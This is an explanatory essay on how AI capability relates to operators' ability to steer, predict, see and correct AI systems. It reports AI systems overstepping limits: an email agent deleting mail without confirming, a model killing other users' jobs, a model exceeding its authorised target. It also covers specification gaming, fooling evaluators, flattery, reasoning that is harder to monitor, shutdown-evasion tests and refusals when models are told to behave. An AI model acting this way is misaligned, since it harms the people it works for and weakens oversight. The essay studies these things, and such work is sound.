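# Does greater capability make AI easier or harder for ordinary operators to steer?

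## What does it mean for an ordinary operator to steer an AI system?

Most people who use an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude control it by typing instructions, choosing settings, approving or refusing the actions it proposes, and interrupting it when something looks wrong. They cannot retrain it or change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An *ordinary operator* is a person in this position, such as a lawyer summarising contracts or a programmer supervising a coding tool.

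OpenAI announced a new model in September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra*, calling it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and telling users they could delegate to it with greater confidence. The announcement implies that people can control AI systems better as the systems become more capable. Some people who work with these systems disagree. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed a successor model that November in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted.

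Testing the claim requires separate definitions of capability and steering. *Capability* is how well a system can perform tasks, as measured by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. *Steering* is getting a system to do what the operator intends, and being able to predict, check and correct what it does. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) studies techniques that steer a model by modifying its internal representations. These techniques are outside the scope of the question because an ordinary operator cannot access those representations.

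Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, give the separation an exact form. Suppose a user puts some value on every possible output. The user's total shortfall then splits in two:

*best possible output − output obtained = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − output obtained)*

The first bracket is the producibility gap, which depends on the model's capability. The second is the steerability gap. A program that can only draw one picture has no steerability gap, because the user always gets the best it can do, but it is useless. As the range of possible outputs grows, there are more ways to miss the one the user wanted. To measure the steerability gap alone, Vafa and colleagues showed people an image that a model had already generated and gave each person five attempts to make the same model reproduce it. Although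 the models were capable of producing the images, raters judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory across ten image models.

### The five parts of steering

A single score for control would conflate several things. Suppose a person gives an assistant access to their email and tells it to tidy the mailbox without deleting anything.

*Compliance* means that the system does what the operator said, which is simple to test here by checking that no message has disappeared. *Intent* means that it does what the operator meant, which is harder. The assistant could empty the inbox without deleting anything by moving four thousand messages into a single archive folder, but the operator would then be unable to find an unpaid invoice. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into miscalibration and side effects. Miscalibration is too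 much or too little of the requested change, such as creating ninety folders where ten would do. A side effect is a change to something the operator never mentioned, such as marking every message as read.

*Prediction* means being able to tell, before the work starts, what the assistant will do, such as whether it will touch the spam folder, unsubscribe from newsletters, or do the same thing next week. An operator who can predict this knows which jobs to hand over and which warnings to add. Pilots had trouble with prediction decades ago, when more elaborate cockpit automation began to surprise them.

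*Visibility* means that the operator can see what the system did. A one-line report that the mailbox is tidy gives almost no visibility. A log of every moved message gives more, but perhaps not much more if it is four thousand lines long and nobody reads it. *Correction* is the power to stop the work or undo it. With a log, the operator can easily move messages back, but can't easily recall an unsubscribe request.

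These parts can move in opposite directions. In one test, OpenAI checked whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The same announcement reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. Averaging these results would hide both the gain in compliance and the loss in one source of visibility.

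### How developers make a model

A language model begins as a network of weights with no skills. In *pretraining*, developers feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, has absorbed a great deal of information, but it continues text more readily than it follows requests.

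The later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into something a person can direct. Developers of leading models disclose little about these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate versions of a whole family of models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Its reasoning models are first trained on examples, learning to imitate some 2.3 million worked answers. Training on preferences follows, using pairs of answers to the same request and shifting the weights towards the better answer in each pair. In the classic form of this stage, people judge which answer is better. Ettinger and colleagues instead built 200,000 pairs by taking the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a very small model.

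The last stage is *reasoning training*, in which the model learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, strengthens whatever led to a good result. Many of the problems have answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. This stage used roughly 100,000 prompts. For the larger Olmo model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days, and all of post-training took about nine.

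Much of a model's responsiveness to instructions comes from a short final stretch of training. This stretch has also become a main source of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. When developers improve this final stretch, they will often change both the model's skill and its obedience.

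### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot returns text, and nothing further happens until a person acts on it. If asked to tidy a mailbox, it proposes a set of folders. An *agent* runs the same kind of model in a loop with tools. Software carries out a command the model writes, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the job ends. The operator checks every step of a chatbot's work by default, but checks an agent's work only where the design provides a pause.

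A case from February 2026 closely resembles the mailbox example. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. It had handled a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She told it to confirm before acting, but on her real inbox it began deleting messages without doing so. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, in which software condenses a long history to fit the amount of text a model can take in at once. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her post on his weblog and described her screenshot, in which deletion commands run while she asks what is going on. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to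 run to the computer that hosted it.

Yue is a specialist, but she had only an ordinary operator's controls then. The system did not comply with her instruction, and she did not predict this because weeks of good behaviour on a test inbox had led her to trust it. That behaviour did not carry over. She could see the commands running, but this was of little use without a working way to stop them. The cause she gives also lies in the software around the model. A far more capable model working from the same condensed history would have lacked the same instruction.

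### Why a new release does not isolate capability

Size, training for obedience, reasoning training and product design all tend to change between releases. Someone who finds this year's system easier to direct than last year's has therefore learned much more about those two products than about how capability affects steering.

GPT-6 Astra is a good example. OpenAI attributes the model to work across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on tests of the model, describes alignment changes from the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also updated the software around the model in Codex, its coding agent. One new feature lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, so a requirement need not be lost when the context fills up. This addresses the kind of failure Yue reported, but an operator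 who benefited from it could easily credit the new model's intelligence instead.

One of OpenAI's own tests suggests that product design can have a large effect. On computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, where a lower score is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% and Astra 2.4%. Adding Auto-review, an automatic check that can deny an agent's actions, lowered the older Sol's score to 4.3%, which by itself closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the two models.

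Published scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI cautions in the system card that its graders, datasets and policies change over time, so readers should not directly compare new results with those in older cards. The benchmark scores in the Astra announcement are the best the model reached at any level of effort, which may not be the level a given operator uses. Products with different names can also share a model, as Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do.

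### Cleaner comparisons

Comparing different sizes within one family of models helps isolate the effect of capability, because those models usually share much of their data and training recipe. Vafa and colleagues found little difference in steerability between sizes of the same image model, with the larger ones only marginally ahead. Chang and colleagues, who asked language models to rewrite texts, found that size helped the models judge how far to go. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.455 between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Size did much less to stop the models from altering other things in the text. On a scale of side effects where 0 means none and 1 means that all of the change went in directions nobody had requested, the best of the Llama models still had a median of 0.718.

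Comparing models within a family isolates the effect of size only if the models differ in nothing else. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes one model for the hardest projects and another for everyday work, and models that share a version number may differ in more than size.

Another approach compares the same model before and after a stage of training. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, did this with the open Qwen3 models at two sizes, 4 and 30 billion parameters. The models faced 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as evading shutdown. Hoscilowicz added a short passage to each prompt that either encouraged or forbade such behaviour, and used the difference between the two resulting rates to measure how far a few words could steer the model. Instruction training widened that difference by 25 percentage points in the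 small model and 44 in the large one. Going from the small model to the large one changed it by −8 points for the base version, +11 for the instruction-trained version and −3 for the reasoning version. In this study, instruction training affected steerability much more than size did, though the test was small, covered a single model family and was scored by another AI model.

A single training stage may change several things at once. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 77.9 after training on examples, 75.9 after training on preferences and 88.2 after reasoning training. Its score on a 2025 mathematics contest rose throughout, from 57.6 to 62.7 to 64.6. The last stage rewarded obedience directly, because its prompts included instruction-following tasks as well as mathematics and code, so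 the IFEval gain may not have come from learning to reason. Ettinger and colleagues also released separate models that had reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, code alone or instruction following alone, which offer a better chance of separating the causes. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes before-and-after comparisons on six open base models, and stage-by-stage comparisons on three of them. All six have only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the leading commercial systems.

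A third comparison, which operators can often make themselves, is between reasoning effort settings. These change how much computation a model spends before it answers, while its weights stay fixed. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, asked GPT-6.2 Astra for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at three settings, at costs of about 12, 18 and 89 cents. Running a set of instructions at each setting would show whether longer reasoning makes a model follow them better, but not whether a larger or better-trained model would.

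None of these designs controls for differences between operators. People who choose the stronger model may be more skilled, or may give it harder work. Randomly assigning people to a stronger or weaker model removes that problem, provided the interface stays the same. Random assignment matters most for studying prediction, visibility and correction, because these depend partly on what a person expects, notices and does in time, so a benchmark that runs a model on its own cannot measure them. Ideally, participants would not know which model they had, since people who believe they have the better one may check its work less.

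## Why might control rise or fall with capability?

People argued about whether smarter machines would be easier to control long before anyone could test it. Their arguments are still useful because each implies a prediction that researchers could check in today's systems, and the predictions conflict.

### Understanding a request takes capability

An assistant that files away an unpaid invoice while tidying a mailbox may lack knowledge of why people keep email. Such knowledge is part of capability, so a more capable system should misinterpret its operator's requests less often.

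Loosemore (2014) made a strong form of the argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He was answering thought experiments in which a superintelligent machine, programmed to maximise human happiness, connects everyone to a dopamine drip. He considered them incoherent because they require a machine clever enough that nobody can stop it, yet obtuse enough to think that benevolence might mean doing something violent to people against their will.

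Loosemore argued that the stories work only if the machine cannot doubt its own reasoning. He called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and argued that no intelligent system could function under it. A machine that understood itself would know that its concepts are vague at the edges, that its knowledge goes out of date, and that it often has to cut a calculation short. If its makers objected to the drip, it would take the objection as a sign of an error. Loosemore traced the problem to designs that derive actions by logic from explicit goal statements. He preferred designs in which many weak constraints jointly determine the action, so that one badly worded goal cannot dominate. Because they are neural networks, today's language models are closer to the designs he preferred.

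If he is right, models should stop taking instructions absurdly literally as they improve. The remaining mistakes should come mostly from facts the operator left out, which a model cannot work out through intelligence alone. A capable system can partly make up for missing facts by asking about them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome.

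Loosemore's reasoning is weak, though, where he expects the machine to treat a protest as evidence of a mistake. An action is a mistake only relative to some goal. If training has given the machine a different goal from the one its makers wanted, it can understand their protest completely and still find nothing wrong with its reasoning.

### Developers can train what they can measure

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" makes a different optimistic case, based largely on the tools people have for shaping AI. Training adjusts a network's weights directly, which nobody can do to a human brain. Belrose and Pope also expected control to last as AI becomes superhuman, because each controllable generation could help control the next. They put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1%, according to a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope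 & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023).

Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Byrnes's post, accepted that last step only if each generation can ensure that the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense. Developers might instead achieve something weaker, such as safeguards that prevent a catastrophe while they get useful work out of a model, and this weaker result would not clearly carry over from one generation to the next.

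Most of these tools belong to developers, and an ordinary operator has none of them. In the same discussion, Belrose considered something like the operator's position. She thought that even with prompts alone, people would be better placed to control AI than to control other humans, because they can run many controlled experiments on it. A manager can't have an employee do the same job a hundred times, with different wording each time and no memory of earlier attempts. But few people who want their mailbox tidied will run a hundred trials first, and anyone who did would need to repeat them when the next model came out.

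Operators get the behaviour that developers have trained. OpenAI admits that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent mid-task as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It says Astra can take in a new requirement and keep the broader task. Anthropic made a similar claim for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that it described in the system card as its most capable at the time. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company's judgement that the model was the best aligned it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure".

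Another commenter on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks, worried about the difference between outputs that look good to human evaluators and outputs that give them what they want. Marks argued that if the reward systematically favours looking good, a network's ability to learn human values easily doesn't solve the problem. For example, raters who enjoy agreement could train a model to flatter them, and the developer's scores would go up.

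This argument also gives capability a smaller role than it first appears to. If compliance improves because developers work on it, capability and compliance rise together only while developers invest in both. Consistent with this, Anthropic later found in its behavioural tests that Claude Mythos 5 was slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview and roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8. One would therefore expect clear gains on whatever developers test, such as obeying stated limits, and little or no gain on what they seldom test, such as whether a user can predict what the model will do.

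### Knowing what someone meant does not make a system act on it

The slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care" sums up the best-known reply to the understanding argument. A genie may understand a wish perfectly and still grant it disastrously, because it acts on its goals, which its makers had to set before it was clever enough to help them. Loosemore quotes an early version from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who accused programmers of imagining a ghost in the machine that reads over its own code and corrects it for them.

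Nate Soares made the same point against Belrose and Pope in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He wrote that nobody had ever disputed that an AI would be able to figure out what humans want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. He compared this to human evolution. People understood how reproduction works, but they invented birth control because their motives no longer matched the goal of reproducing. Soares expected an AI's motives to match people's wishes in the situations covered by training, but to diverge when the situation or the system's abilities change.

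Pope replied beneath the post that Soares had misread the essay, whose claim was about the order in which a network learns things. Pope argued that human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, so a system would become aligned before it became capable enough to be dangerous. Pope also rejected the comparison with evolution, because evolution and machine learning work by different mechanisms. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position between the two. It grants that a system can know what "honesty" means without being motivated by it, but points out that current models, unlike the imagined genie, need to understand such concepts very early in their development.

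Soares's argument shows that understanding doesn't guarantee obedience, but not how often a system trained to be helpful will fail. Researchers could test the argument by asking a model what the user wanted and then checking whether the model does it. If the model correctly describes the purpose of a task and then defeats that purpose, a lack of understanding can't explain the failure. If the argument is right, failures should also cluster in situations that differ from training, possibly after a long run of good behaviour.

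### A stronger optimiser finds more flaws in its target

Developers train a model towards a target such as a score, a set of tests or the approval of raters. The target nearly always leaves out something they care about. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of systems that satisfied the target without doing the intended task. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

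Krakovna and colleagues explain why better algorithms could make a flawed target a bigger problem. Even when the target is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the one its designers wanted. A poorer algorithm would never find that solution, so it may produce something closer to what they intended. A target can therefore work well for years and then fail with a stronger system. The same kind of search also produces welcome surprises, such as Move 37, which astonished experts and proved pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol.

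Models can also learn to fool the people who evaluate them. In another of the 60 examples, human evaluators judged from a camera image whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be holding it. Flattery could work in much the same way if a model learns that agreeing with users earns approval more easily than being right. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Marks added that training can reward tricking the evaluator only once the model can do it well. Such behaviour might therefore appear quite suddenly as models grow.

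The argument depends on the target staying fixed, but developers can revise it to close a loophole once they have seen it. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that skill in specifying tasks has to keep pace with skill in solving them. The Lego case is also partly evidence against the argument. Flipping the block was much easier than picking it up and stacking it, so an arm that could stack easily would have gained less from the shortcut. Greater capability should therefore lead to more gaming where the target is loosely specified and the loophole takes skill to find, and perhaps less where a weak system cheats because it can't do the job.

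### People give a trusted system more authority and check it less

A system could improve in every respect and still leave its operator with more unnoticed failures, because the operator may give it more work and check less of it. Suppose an assistant fails at 4 tasks in 100. Its operator gives it 50 tasks a week, checks them all, and catches two failures on average. A better assistant fails at 1 task in 100, so the operator gives it 400 tasks a week and checks a tenth of them at random. On average, it fails four times a week, and 3.6 of those failures go unnoticed.

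Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. In its risk report, the company notes that people use the model more autonomously than any earlier one, and that its skill in software and security makes it better at getting around restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology repeats Anthropic's analogy in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, seasoned mountaineering guide might put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because people will follow an expert up mountains where they would never follow a beginner.

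Wide access also makes an ordinary error more damaging. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation job on a server. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model did so in a way that took down all similar evaluations for every user. Without access to other people's jobs, it could have spoiled only the researcher's own work.

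Some forms of checking may get harder at the same time. Astra's written reasoning has become harder for people to monitor, which OpenAI attributes to the model's greater control over what it writes on simple tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

However, operators choose how much to delegate, and one who keeps the same permissions and checks gets a safer system when the failure rate falls. Checking less can also be sensible if failures are easy to undo. Because the effect depends on what people do with a better system, a benchmark that holds the system's authority constant will miss it. A sign of this effect would be test scores that improve from one release to the next while operators report more surprises, or more serious ones.

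### Perhaps the link depends on training

Hoscilowicz did not assume a link between capability and control in either direction, and set out three hypotheses. Hypothesis A is that high capability does not imply low steerability. Hypothesis B, "control collapse", is that methods which once suppressed a misbehaviour stop working or become brittle as capability and agency grow. Hypothesis C is that attackers can steer a model almost as easily as its builders can, at least when the builders publish the weights. Hypothesis C bears on Belrose and Pope's essay, which counted jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules) as a method of control. Jailbreaks do show that prompts can steer a model, but when one works, the developer has lost control of the model to someone else.

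The experiment's encouraging passage told the model to prioritise completing its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The forbidding passage required transparency and prohibited behaviour such as deception, evading monitoring, resisting shutdown and self-replication. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response proposed or endorsed such behaviour.

| Qwen3 model | Misbehaviour when encouraged | Misbehaviour when forbidden | Gap in points | Refusals when forbidden |
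|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 66% | 24% | 42 | 0% |
| 30B base | 60% | 25% | 35 | 3% |
| 4B instruction-trained | 72% | 4% | 68 | 6% |
| 30B instruction-trained | 82% | 3% | 79 | 20% |
| 4B reasoning | 82% | 10% | 72 | 3% |
| 30B reasoning | 73% | 4% | 69 | 21% |

The results modestly support Hypothesis A, in that a few words still changed the larger models' behaviour a lot. They are much weaker evidence that larger models are easier to restrain. Under the passage forbidding misbehaviour, the smaller instruction-trained model misbehaved in three of 71 answers (4.23%) and the larger in two (2.82%). Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into differences of a few points. The gap between the two passages was wider for the larger model almost entirely because it misbehaved more often when encouraged to, which most operators wouldn't call better control. The larger trained models also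 refused far more often when told to behave, and a refusal may leave the operator's job undone.

The study measures how far short passages shift a model's outputs, not how well users reach their goals. The forbidding passage named much of the behaviour the judge was looking for, whereas an operator would have to guess in advance what to forbid. Hypothesis B is also largely untested, because each model gave a single written response and took no actions. If the link between capability and control depends on training, differences in training recipe should matter more than differences in size, and control should not consistently rise or fall with capability across all the measures.

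### What each argument predicts

Several of the arguments below can be true at once because they concern different parts of steering. A new model might misread fewer requests than its predecessor but exploit more loopholes and surprise its operator more often.

| Argument | Instructions | Gaming | Flattery | Operator surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding takes capability | Fewer misreadings | Less, as the system grasps the purpose | Less, if users want the truth | Less |
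| Developers train what they measure | Better where tested | Less on known loopholes | Less if penalised, more if raters reward it | Little change |
| Knowing is not acting | Good in familiar settings, unreliable in new ones | Persists even when the model can state the purpose | Persists even when the model knows the right answer | Sudden failures after good behaviour |
| Stronger optimisers find flaws | Wording kept, purpose missed | More on loose targets | More if approval is the target | More, both good and bad |
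| Trust brings delegation | No change per task | No change per task, but people catch less | No change per answer, but people catch less | More, and costlier |
| The link depends on training | Varies with training | Varies with training | Varies with training | Varies with training and product design |

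## Do more capable models follow instructions better?

GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model from OpenAI, wrote fluent text but often failed to do what people asked. This was an early disappointment, because if understanding a request takes capability, larger models should follow instructions better even without special training. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. Like other base models, it continued the text it was given, and one writing exercise often follows another.

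*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's remedy. The company hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the outputs of early versions. It then trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. The resulting InstructGPT models had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

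Raters preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

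Training for obedience can therefore outweigh a hundredfold difference in size, but this doesn't make size irrelevant. The raters judged overall quality, which mixes obedience with accuracy and style. They also noted whether answers respected explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, and InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on this too. But the main comparison on this measure pooled the three model sizes, so we can't tell from it whether the larger InstructGPT models respected limits better than the smallest.

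The training made the model more responsive to bad requests as well as good ones. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and much more toxic text when told to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that its performance fell when one instruction contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Later researchers would study this weakness closely.

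### How researchers score instruction following

The easiest instructions to score are those that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, attached constraints of this kind to 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions. Their benchmark, MathIF, gives a third of the problems one constraint, a third two and a third three. It has two scores for obedience. Let *I* be 1 for a constraint that the response satisfies and 0 for one that it breaks. For a prompt with *n* constraints:

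*hard accuracy = I₁ × I₂ × … × Iₙ*

*soft accuracy = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) ÷ n*

Suppose a prompt asks how many pencils there are in 40 boxes of 30, and requires an answer that is under 500 words, contains no commas and ends with "Any other questions?". A model explains the multiplication in sixty words, gives the total as 1,200 and ends with the right phrase. The comma in "1,200" breaks the second constraint, so the three values of *I* are 1, 0 and 1. Hard accuracy is 0 and soft accuracy is two-thirds. The total is correct, but MathIF scores mathematical correctness separately. A model's overall result is its average across all the prompts.

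The gap between hard and soft accuracy widens as prompts include more constraints. If a model satisfies each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, it fully obeys 80% of prompts with one constraint, 64% with two and 51% with three. Its soft accuracy stays at 80% throughout. Fu and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with hard accuracy falling as they added constraints and soft accuracy holding steady or rising. Hard accuracy is the better guide for an operator whose website rejects any entry that breaks a rule, while soft accuracy is more informative when someone can easily correct a single mistake.

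Some of the older tests have little room left to show improvement. IFEval, the test of checkable instructions on which the small Olmo 3 reasoning model reached 88.2, has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 90.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's leading models in early 2025. The two figures may come from slightly different scoring rules, but if a 7-billion-parameter model nearly matches a leading commercial one, the test is close to its ceiling and reveals little about the best models of 2026.

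ComplexBench, which Li and colleagues also used, is harder. It has 1,150 instructions whose parts can depend on one another, and a model that fails one part automatically fails everything that depends on it. The best score was about 71%.

High scores on checkable constraints may also overstate how well a model follows instructions in general. Developers can easily train models on these constraints, because the program that grades the test can also grade answers during training. A model trained to meet word limits may be no better at following an instruction to be tactful, which no simple program can check.

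### Larger models adopt a viewpoint more easily

Operators often want something less mechanical, such as a reply that suits a particular audience. In *STEER-BENCH*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as parents and people who have chosen not to have children. They gave 13 models sample answers in the style of one community, then asked multiple-choice questions to see whether the models picked the answer that community would favour.

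Larger versions of the same model generally did better. Accuracy rose from the 3-billion to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and from the 3-billion to the 70-billion version of Llama 3. But on many subjects the Qwen models stopped improving at 32 billion parameters or got slightly worse after that. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two of the cheaper commercial models, beat several large open models, and DeepSeek-V3 did poorly however the researchers prompted it.

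This is some of the better evidence that understanding instructions takes capability. To answer as a community would, a model has to infer what members believe from a dozen examples and what it already knows about them. A small model may fail because it can't do this, even if it has been trained to comply.

The method that worked best, putting examples in the prompt, is one that ordinary operators can use. It beat retraining the model on the examples for most of the models that Chen and colleagues tried both ways. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters scored 60.7% with examples in the prompt and 56.5% after retraining.

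The best models reached only about 65%, against a reported 81% for human experts, but the two figures are at best roughly comparable. In the study's validation exercise, people chose between just two answers. Their agreement with the answer key was 0.815 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and so isn't a percentage of correct answers. GPT-4o also wrote the questions and the key, which may favour models that resemble it.

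### Reasoning models often drop constraints

The evidence that more capable models don't always follow instructions better comes mainly from reasoning models. Fu and colleagues tested 23 of them on MathIF. The best, Qwen3-14B, obeyed every constraint in only 50.71% of prompts, and the larger Qwen3-32B did so in 43.81%.

| Qwen3 model | Problems solved, no constraints | Prompts with every constraint obeyed |
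|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 40.95% | 27.86% |
| 1.7B | 62.38% | 30.24% |
| 4B | 68.10% | 44.05% |
| 8B | 69.52% | 37.86% |
| 14B | 71.43% | 50.71% |
| 32B | 72.62% | 43.81% |

Mathematical skill rose with every increase in model size. Instruction-following also rose overall, but it dropped twice. The two largest models differed by 29 prompts out of 420, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so their order is not very certain. In another family, trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, instruction-following rose steadily with size, from 17.14% at 1.5 billion parameters to 42.62% at 32 billion. Size therefore seems to help within a family, though not reliably. It is a poor guide across families, since a 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did worse than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

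Fu and colleagues tested four smaller models before and after reasoning training to measure its effect. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average mathematics score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 13.59% to 28.39%, but lowered its hard accuracy on MathIF from 15.95% to 10.48%. Training the model to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning raised its mathematics score further, to 32.82%, and lowered its hard accuracy to 7.62%.

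The other three models lost about two points or less, or at most nine of 420 prompts. All four also started from very low scores, so these experiments provide little evidence of what reasoning training does to a model that already follows instructions well. The choice of rewards also matters. The training rewarded correct answers but not keeping to a word limit. Adding a small reward for separating the reasoning from the answer restored most of the 7-billion-parameter model's lost score, bringing it to 14.52%, but did little for the two models that specialised in mathematics.

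Li and colleagues ran the same models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, so differences in training could not explain the results. On IFEval, reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%. On ComplexBench, every model did worse with the prompt.

Reasoning also lowered the scores of stronger models. On IFEval, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fell from 85.6% to 77.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5% to 79.5%. But the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4 points, whether it was prompted to reason or used its built-in reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-V3 lost 0.9 points when prompted to reason. These small losses suggest that reasoning need not make a model much worse at following instructions.

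Li and colleagues then read through more than 1,500 responses to see what had gone wrong. Reasoning often helped with fiddly formatting and wording requirements, such as producing a valid data file or using the letter q at least six times. It hurt when the model concentrated on the content and forgot a simple limit, such as a word count. It also led models to add things nobody had asked for, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to be entirely in another language. Many of these additions would be welcome if the operator had not ruled them out.

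### Why reasoning might crowd out a constraint

One possible explanation lies in how language models use earlier text. To produce each new word, a model assigns a weight to every word before it, and these *attention weights* determine how much each earlier word contributes. Li and colleagues located the words in each prompt that stated a constraint and measured the average weight that they received while the model wrote its answer. They then compared the two ways of answering:

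*attention drop = average weight when answering directly − average weight when answering after reasoning*

Attention to the constraint fell in most cases. In the small Qwen2.5 model examined most closely, it fell further on average when reasoning had made the answer follow the instructions less well. This fits the idea that the model loses track of the constraint, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Attention weights add up to one, so several hundred words of reasoning will usually take some weight away from the prompt, even when the model goes on to obey it. The measurement also doesn't show whether the lost attention caused the failures.

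Fu and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by letting a model reason and then repeating the constraints just before it answered. Hard accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, though the share of problems it solved fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The reminder might have worked for reasons other than distance, such as added emphasis, but the size of the gain shows that the model could satisfy many of the constraints it had been breaking.

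The two studies disagree about whether longer reasoning harms instruction following more. On MathIF, models broke more constraints when their reasoning was longer. Problem difficulty may explain some of this, because hard problems call for longer reasoning and models also broke more constraints on them. Fu and colleagues partly addressed this by forcing a model to keep reasoning after it tried to stop, and its soft accuracy declined as the reasoning grew. They ran that test on one 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the easiest problems. Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between reasoning length and instruction following in their own tests. Operators can't count on a lower effort setting to make a model follow instructions better.

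Operators can't usually insert text into a commercial model's reasoning, but they can ask the model to check its answer against the instructions. When Li and colleagues tried this on IFEval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 92.1%, above its score without any reasoning. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters rose from 57.7% to 74.3%. The smallest Llama model fell from 40.7% to 34.9%, perhaps because it was too weak to judge its own work. So capability can help a model catch its own mistakes, at least when the instructions are simple. On ComplexBench, which has more complex instructions, checking lowered the scores of 10 of the 14 models.

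### Have newer reasoning models closed the gap?

All the reasoning models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since had time to reward instruction following and reasoning together, as the Olmo 3 developers did late in 2025. Their small model's IFEval score rose during reasoning training, whereas instruction following got worse when Fu's group rewarded only mathematics.

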